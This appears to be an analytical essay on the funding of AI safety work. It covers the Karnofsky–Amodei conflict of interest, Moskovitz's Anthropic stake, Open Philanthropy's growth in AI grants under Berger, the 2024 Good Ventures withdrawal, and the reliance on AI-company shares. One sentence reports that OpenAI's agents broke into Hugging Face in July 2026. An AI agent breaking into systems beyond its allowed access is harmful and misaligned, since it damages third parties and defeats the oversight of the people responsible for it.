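People raised the problem before Karnofsky worked at Anthropic. When he announced in *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy* (2023) that he planned to work on safety standards, an EA Forum commenter called Ofer noted that Amodei owned shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Ofer added that Open Philanthropy, under Karnofsky's leadership, had decided in 2017 to generally stop publishing its staff's personal relationships with the groups it funded, and asked how he would handle such conflicts now. Ofer worried that companies could design self-regulation mainly to look helpful and so avoid government rules, and that people with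 a conflict of interest might go along with this without realising they were biased.

Karnofsky answered about a month later. Amodei had made a pledge, which was not legally binding, to donate 80% of her Anthropic shares, but she had not pledged any of her OpenAI shares. Karnofsky often began meetings by mentioning the conflict. He thought he might only give advice, without formal powers, or even decide that he could not work on standards at all. He did not discuss the 2017 decision on disclosure.

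The question came up again when he moved to Carnegie, where he might influence national policy. A commenter, Adam Scholl, asked whether he would do something about the shares, such as selling them. Karnofsky replied that Amodei had no plans to sell them all, that it was her decision, and that the shares carried important voting rights. Selling would not make him impartial anyway, since he would still be married to the company's president. He added that nearly everything he advocated would reduce the value of the shares if it had any effect.

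That last defence is harder to apply to version 3.0, which removed a commitment that he thought could badly damage the company. His arguments for the change may still be right, and outside analysts accepted several of them. But readers have good reason to give more weight to the arguments that people outside Anthropic can check than to his account of how the old policy felt inside the company.

In July 2025 Wiblin guessed that the family's stake was worth tens or perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars. By October 2026 it was worth about $14 billion, according to *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg 2026), which used the company's filing for its public offering. Each co-founder had about 240 million shares. If Amodei's pledge still covers 80% of her shares, about $2.8 billion worth lies outside it. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he had never cared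 about money but did not expect people to believe him. He called the concern "totally legitimate" and asked people to judge his arguments without trusting him.

### Moskovitz's investment

Moskovitz and Tuna were among Anthropic's earliest investors. Moskovitz was also a board observer, able to attend meetings but not vote, so he had less formal power there than Karnofsky once had on OpenAI's board. The New York Times described the investment on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, and valued the stake in the billions of dollars. *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reposted the article's opening.

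In early 2025 the couple transferred the shares to a nonprofit so that they would not personally profit from selling them, according to their spokesman, Mike Levine. Levine declined to name the nonprofit, which makes it hard for outsiders to find out who controls the shares or what the proceeds will pay for. The transfer does not end every interest in Anthropic's success, since a nonprofit that holds shares will have more to spend if their price rises.

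Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from the offering and another $26 billion privately, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Moskovitz told the Times that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing". He thought AI was advancing too quickly, and that Anthropic and all its leading competitors should "slow down and stop racing".

Other early sympathisers also had doubts. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that some prominent figures in AI safety had openly broken with the company in the months before the offering. On the day of the offering, more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI. Moskovitz was milder in his statement and asked every leading company to slow down.

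Karnofsky also wants AI development to slow down. In 2024 he pointed out that he had publicly said the world would pause AI development if it were up to him, and a year later he told 80,000 Hours that a slower pace would probably be better for the world. But he opposes committing one company in advance to stop while the others continue. Moskovitz did not specify in his statement whether he wanted the companies to slow down together, which would be compatible with Karnofsky's position, or Anthropic to slow down whatever its rivals do. In the second case, the two men disagree about tactics.

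## What happened to AI risk funding under Berger

When Jack Malde worried in February 2023 that longtermist giving might fall under Berger, Moskovitz told him to expect a rise. AI funding did rise, slowly until the end of 2024 and then very fast. Before growth sped up, Good Ventures stopped paying for some work that Open Philanthropy's staff wanted to fund.

### Moskovitz's forecast

Moskovitz made his forecast of an "expected increase, not decrease" in a comment on Karnofsky's post announcing his leave. The FTX Future Fund, a large donor to AI safety and pandemic prevention, had disappeared a few months earlier when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed. Over about five years, Moskovitz had also come to expect powerful AI sooner. Good Ventures had not spent its full theoretical budget in 2022, so it had room to give more.

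He thought catastrophic risks were short of money "even without longtermism math", meaning that the danger to people alive today justified more spending, whatever one believed about future generations. This was his best answer to Malde, because a chief executive did not have to be a longtermist to accept it.

Berger seems to have accepted it. Open Philanthropy's available assets had fallen by half, then recovered to about three-quarters of their peak. A funder with less money has to raise its bar, the amount of good per dollar it requires from a grant. In his review of 2023, Berger, who had worked mainly on global health and wellbeing, wrote that global health should bear more of the cuts because its grants were closer together in value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that most health grants do between 1 and 1.2 times as much good as the bar requires, while grants on catastrophic risks range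 from 1 to 20 times. If the bar rises by 20%, most of the health grants fall below it and most of the others still clear it.

### AI grants since 2023

Grants to reduce catastrophic risks were already growing fast before Berger became responsible for them. The AI figures for the following years count different things. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) covers only technical research on making AI systems safe and controllable. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 guide for people seeking or giving grants, adds up the public grants from two of the organisation's funds. The 2023 figure is less reliable because Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* takes it from a secondary source.

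| Year | Amount | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About $46 million | AI safety, apparently of all kinds | Longterm Wiki |
| 2024 | $46 million | Technical research only | Coefficient Giving |
| 2025 | $157 million | Technical research only, in more than 200 grants | Coefficient Giving |
| 2025 | About $400 million | 226 public grants on AI and other catastrophic risks | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
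| 2026 | $1 billion | A guess at AI safety grants for the whole year | *AI safety funder bulletin* |

Spending on technical research, the only category with comparable figures for two years, more than tripled. Although the amounts for 2023 and 2024 match, total AI giving probably rose between those years if the 2023 amount includes policy work and training.

The $400 million is a rough estimate. The technical team alone made more than 200 grants in 2025, so a count of 226 for all AI work suggests many grants are missing from the public list. On the other hand, one of the two funds covers catastrophic risks in general, and some of its grants may have little to do with AI.

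The $1 billion figure for 2026 is probably too high. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reported that Coefficient Giving was on track to give away $2 billion that year. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) confirmed that the organization had committed half of that to GiveWell's recommendations. That would leave about $1 billion for AI, biosecurity, farm animals, science and housing together.

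In March 2025 Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy's technical spending in 2024 had been too slow and that the organisation was now catching up. It had struggled to hire qualified senior people and had been disappointed by the results of its earlier technical grants. Meanwhile, AI models had become capable enough for researchers to test predictions about dangerous behaviour by experiment, and Open Philanthropy had been slow to see how much more a grant could now achieve. The organisation had also recognised early that information security mattered, including work to stop people stealing model weights, but for several years nobody there had clearly been in charge of grants for it.

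In early 2025 the technical team invited proposals from researchers, planning to spend at least $40 million within a few months. It also changed its approval process to move faster. It spent almost four times that minimum over the year.

In the 2026 letter Berger warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically again that year, because his staff had to choose between giving more to existing groups and helping to start new ones. New groups take far more staff time for each dollar at first, but some grow enormously. In 2019 the organisation gave $250,000 to a student project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Its first round had five fellows, and by 2026 MATS was running several rounds a year with about 100 people in each. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving was looking for more founders through *Project Tailwind*, its call for ambitious new AI safety initiatives.

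### The withdrawal of June 2024

Good Ventures also made cuts during the slow period. In June 2024 it announced that it was leaving "a handful of sub-causes" and would not, by default, enter new causes in the near term. The cuts came to less than 5% of its annual grants and less than 10% of any one area. Open Philanthropy had recently been giving a little over $750 million a year, so the cuts were probably worth less than $40 million a year. Good Ventures wrote that it had expanded too quickly and that each new cause took a lot of its leaders' time and energy. It stressed that the decision was its own, not the staff's, and was not a judgement on the value of the work.

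The announcement did not list the sub-causes. Berger named one new area that his staff had wanted to explore but Good Ventures would not fund: research on whether AI systems, or "digital minds", could have moral status. Later statements indicate that Good Ventures had also restricted right-of-centre work on AI policy and macrostrategy (broad research on humanity's long-run prospects). Commenters also reported cuts outside AI, to work on wild animals, insects and farmed shrimp.

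Good Ventures was entitled to do this under the 2012 rule that each side controlled its own money. But that rule was based on the assumption that the adviser might have other money to spend, and in these areas Open Philanthropy had almost none. If the staff rated a $2 million project on digital minds above everything else they were considering, for example, they could act on that rating only if they had a second donor to send the project to.

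Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the discussion site LessWrong, argued that the staff could no longer make many of their most valuable grants. Berger agreed that the effect was "non-trivial", but thought it was a matter of judgement whether to call it huge. He also confirmed that Good Ventures had not deferred to Open Philanthropy on the costs and benefits. Moskovitz replied that the problem was inseparable from the lack of other donors the staff could refer the grants to.

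Moskovitz defended the decision at length in the same public discussion. The forum now shows his comments without a name, but people who replied to him called him Dustin. Much of his argument was that the world would hold him and Tuna responsible for everything their money made possible, even if somebody else had chosen the grant. For example, many people in San Francisco blamed them for supporting a controversial district attorney, when the only connection was a 2019 grant for unrelated work to a group that later backed him. Moskovitz had once suggested giving a large sum to an independent grantmaker that could make unusual grants without involving him, but his team persuaded him that critics would ignore the distinction.

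He also found it tiring to answer for causes he was not convinced by. He had thought about insect welfare for a long time, for example, and still wasn't sure that it deserved money that could help chickens, cows or pigs. Each such area was small, but they kept multiplying, and he had deferred to others until it became too much. He did not deny that digital minds might matter morally, but he feared that the subject would make people think AI safety was about machines becoming conscious, when AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways. He preferred that another funder support that research and explain it to the public.

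Finally, Moskovitz had disagreed with too many outcomes to leave these choices to the staff, and he wrote that experience had not given him enough trust in Open Philanthropy's judgement. He had first tried to remove individual problems, but he couldn't predict from a proposal which grants he would regret. This was a larger change than the loss of 5% of the grants suggests. Tuna had told Stanford PACS that she relied on her colleagues' judgement when the AI grants began, and now her husband was openly limiting how much he relied on it.

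Habryka had a stake in the dispute, because Open Philanthropy had stopped funding everything his organisation did apart from LessWrong. He thought that people trying to control AI systems had a duty to ask whether those systems had moral value, and that intelligent outsiders would understand why. He also believed that unusual research of this kind had drawn other rich donors to AI safety, including Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, so cutting it could reduce the field's total funding. He described the new policy as closer to a blacklist than a change of priorities, and wanted Moskovitz to judge groups by their effect on AI risk and let them choose their own methods.

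Another commenter observed that nearly all the recent bad press about effective altruism had concerned work that Good Ventures was still funding. This weakens the case that the cuts would protect anyone's reputation. Moskovitz expected plenty of criticism to continue, but thought that doing fewer things would attract less of it. He objected to people reducing his reasons to public relations, and his complaints about time and trust don't depend on press coverage.

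Habryka and Moskovitz agreed that the field needed more donors. Habryka complained that Open Philanthropy had discouraged and refused to fund his attempts to build systems through which other donors could give. Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear it. He hoped new donors would give through Open Philanthropy and offered to leave its board if that would help. Habryka thought the staff would still worry about Moskovitz's reputation when they advised anyone else, so a new donor would do better with a separate organisation.

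On 1 October 2025, Good Ventures partly reversed the decision. It was again open to recommendations on digital minds, and would also consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, as well as macrostrategy and a few other small areas, case by case. Open Philanthropy did not consider this a huge change, because it was by then working with more donors and could send them grants that Good Ventures did not want. In 2026 Habryka announced Lightcone Commons, a new way of distributing grants from several donors. *AI safety funder bulletin* lists Moskovitz among the first funders of Lightcone Commons.

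### More donors and a new name

Berger responded to the withdrawal in 2024 by looking for other donors sooner than planned. Open Philanthropy had always intended to advise more donors once it could spend as much as Tuna and Moskovitz wanted to give, and by 2024 it was close to that point. Berger said donors other than Good Ventures supplied about 15% of the money Open Philanthropy raised or directed that year. In 2025 their contribution more than doubled to over $200 million, roughly a fifth of the total.

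In the 2026 letter, Coefficient Giving explained that it had changed its name from Open Philanthropy in November 2025 to reflect its work with many donors. A month earlier, it had renamed its AI programme "Navigating Transformative AI", partly because its focus on reducing risks had led some people to think it opposed AI in general. Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025) said that the programme's priorities had not changed and that the vast majority of its grants still aimed to prevent catastrophes. But Coefficient Giving expected to broaden the programme over time and was interested in work on the benefits of AI.

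New donors to Coefficient Giving do not necessarily make AI safety less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna, because they may fund other causes. The organisation's first fund for several donors, for example, raised $104 million to fight lead poisoning. According to the bulletin's rough figures, Coefficient Giving supplied almost three-quarters of the AI safety money in 2025 from the funders the bulletin covers. The next largest, the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy, directed about $60 million. Funding is much less concentrated in the bulletin's projections for 2026, which include $350 million through Longview and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI.

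### How much was due to Berger

The reasons for spending more on AI mostly did not come from Berger. FTX collapsed before he ran the organisation alone, and Moskovitz had already decided that catastrophic risks needed more money. Malde was right that Berger's background made him an unlikely advocate for work on AI risk. Berger admitted in the 2026 letter that he had at first doubted that AI risk was as important, or as easy to reduce, as his colleagues believed. For several years he half-expected AI progress to slow, and each year it did not. He changed his mind largely because of events that any chief executive would have seen.

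Even with willing funders and alarming news, Open Philanthropy couldn't raise technical spending quickly without people who could find and judge good projects, and hiring them was Berger's job. Technical spending jumped after Peter Favaloro and Emily Oehlsen took over the AI grants. Berger deserves some credit for those appointments and some blame for the delay before them, though he inherited a shortage of leaders from Karnofsky's years, and nobody can know whether Karnofsky would have fixed it sooner.

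Growing wealth explains only part of the jump. The organisation's total giving rose by just over half in 2025. If technical AI grants had risen at the same rate, they would have reached about $70 million, less than half the actual figure. The rest of the increase came from a decision to favour this work, while better models were also making the research more useful.

Moskovitz and Tuna still have the greatest influence on how fast the whole organisation spends. Reid, who runs its global health work, wrote in November 2026 that their wish to give faster was the main reason for its accelerated giving. He was announcing another $3.5 billion for GiveWell's recommendations, which brought the commitment for 2026 to 2028 to $4.5 billion. Because global health funding is also growing very quickly, AI's share of the budget could fall even while the amount rises, and Moskovitz's forecast covered only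 the amount.

### Money from AI companies

Berger told Smith in September 2026 that AI fortunes could soon add around $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That is four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends, but less than a tenth of all American giving. He was drawing on a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. According to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026), Ransohoff estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees had about $370 billion for charity between them. Spending 10% of that each year would come to $37 billion.

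The forecast depended on both companies going public, and Anthropic did so on 19 November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Anthropic has also promised 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion at that valuation, to its own fund. But Olson (2026) reported in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the company plans to keep much of its safety research in-house and use the fund for other kinds of giving. Money for outside scrutiny of AI companies is more likely to come from individual shareholders and the OpenAI Foundation.

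TNW argued that scrutiny of AI companies was becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". It cited Redwood Research, a nonprofit that received about $36.6 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating with two researchers from METR. Most of Coefficient Giving's money so far has come from Facebook shares, but much of the next wave of funding will come from shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that groups like Redwood examine. TNW warned that if those shares fall, the money for checking AI systems will shrink just as the need for it grows.

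In his interview, which appeared the day before, Berger defended philanthropy's role on the grounds that governments move too slowly and that companies should not regulate themselves. He also said that Coefficient Giving was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", but he did not address the point about share prices. A field with many donors can still be fragile if they all hold shares in the same few companies, and they may also be reluctant to fund work that could lower the value of their shares.

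Existing donors may be exposed as well. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked what would happen if the leading companies lost 80% of their value within two years, and suspected that Moskovitz was already "pretty leveraged into AI". Moskovitz and Tuna have moved their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit, but the shares could still lose value. An 80% fall would cut Ransohoff's $37 billion a year to about $7 billion. Coefficient Giving also has AI investments, though it has promised future equity from them to malaria nets, according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*.

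One commenter on Chen's questions thought a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would also be worth less in that world. This is plausible if share prices fall because AI has stopped improving, but much less so if they fall because competition has destroyed profits or an AI system has caused a disaster, since the models would then be as dangerous as before. When Open Philanthropy's own assets fell by half, it protected its grants on catastrophic risks by cutting global health more heavily, which a donor who funds only AI safety could not do.
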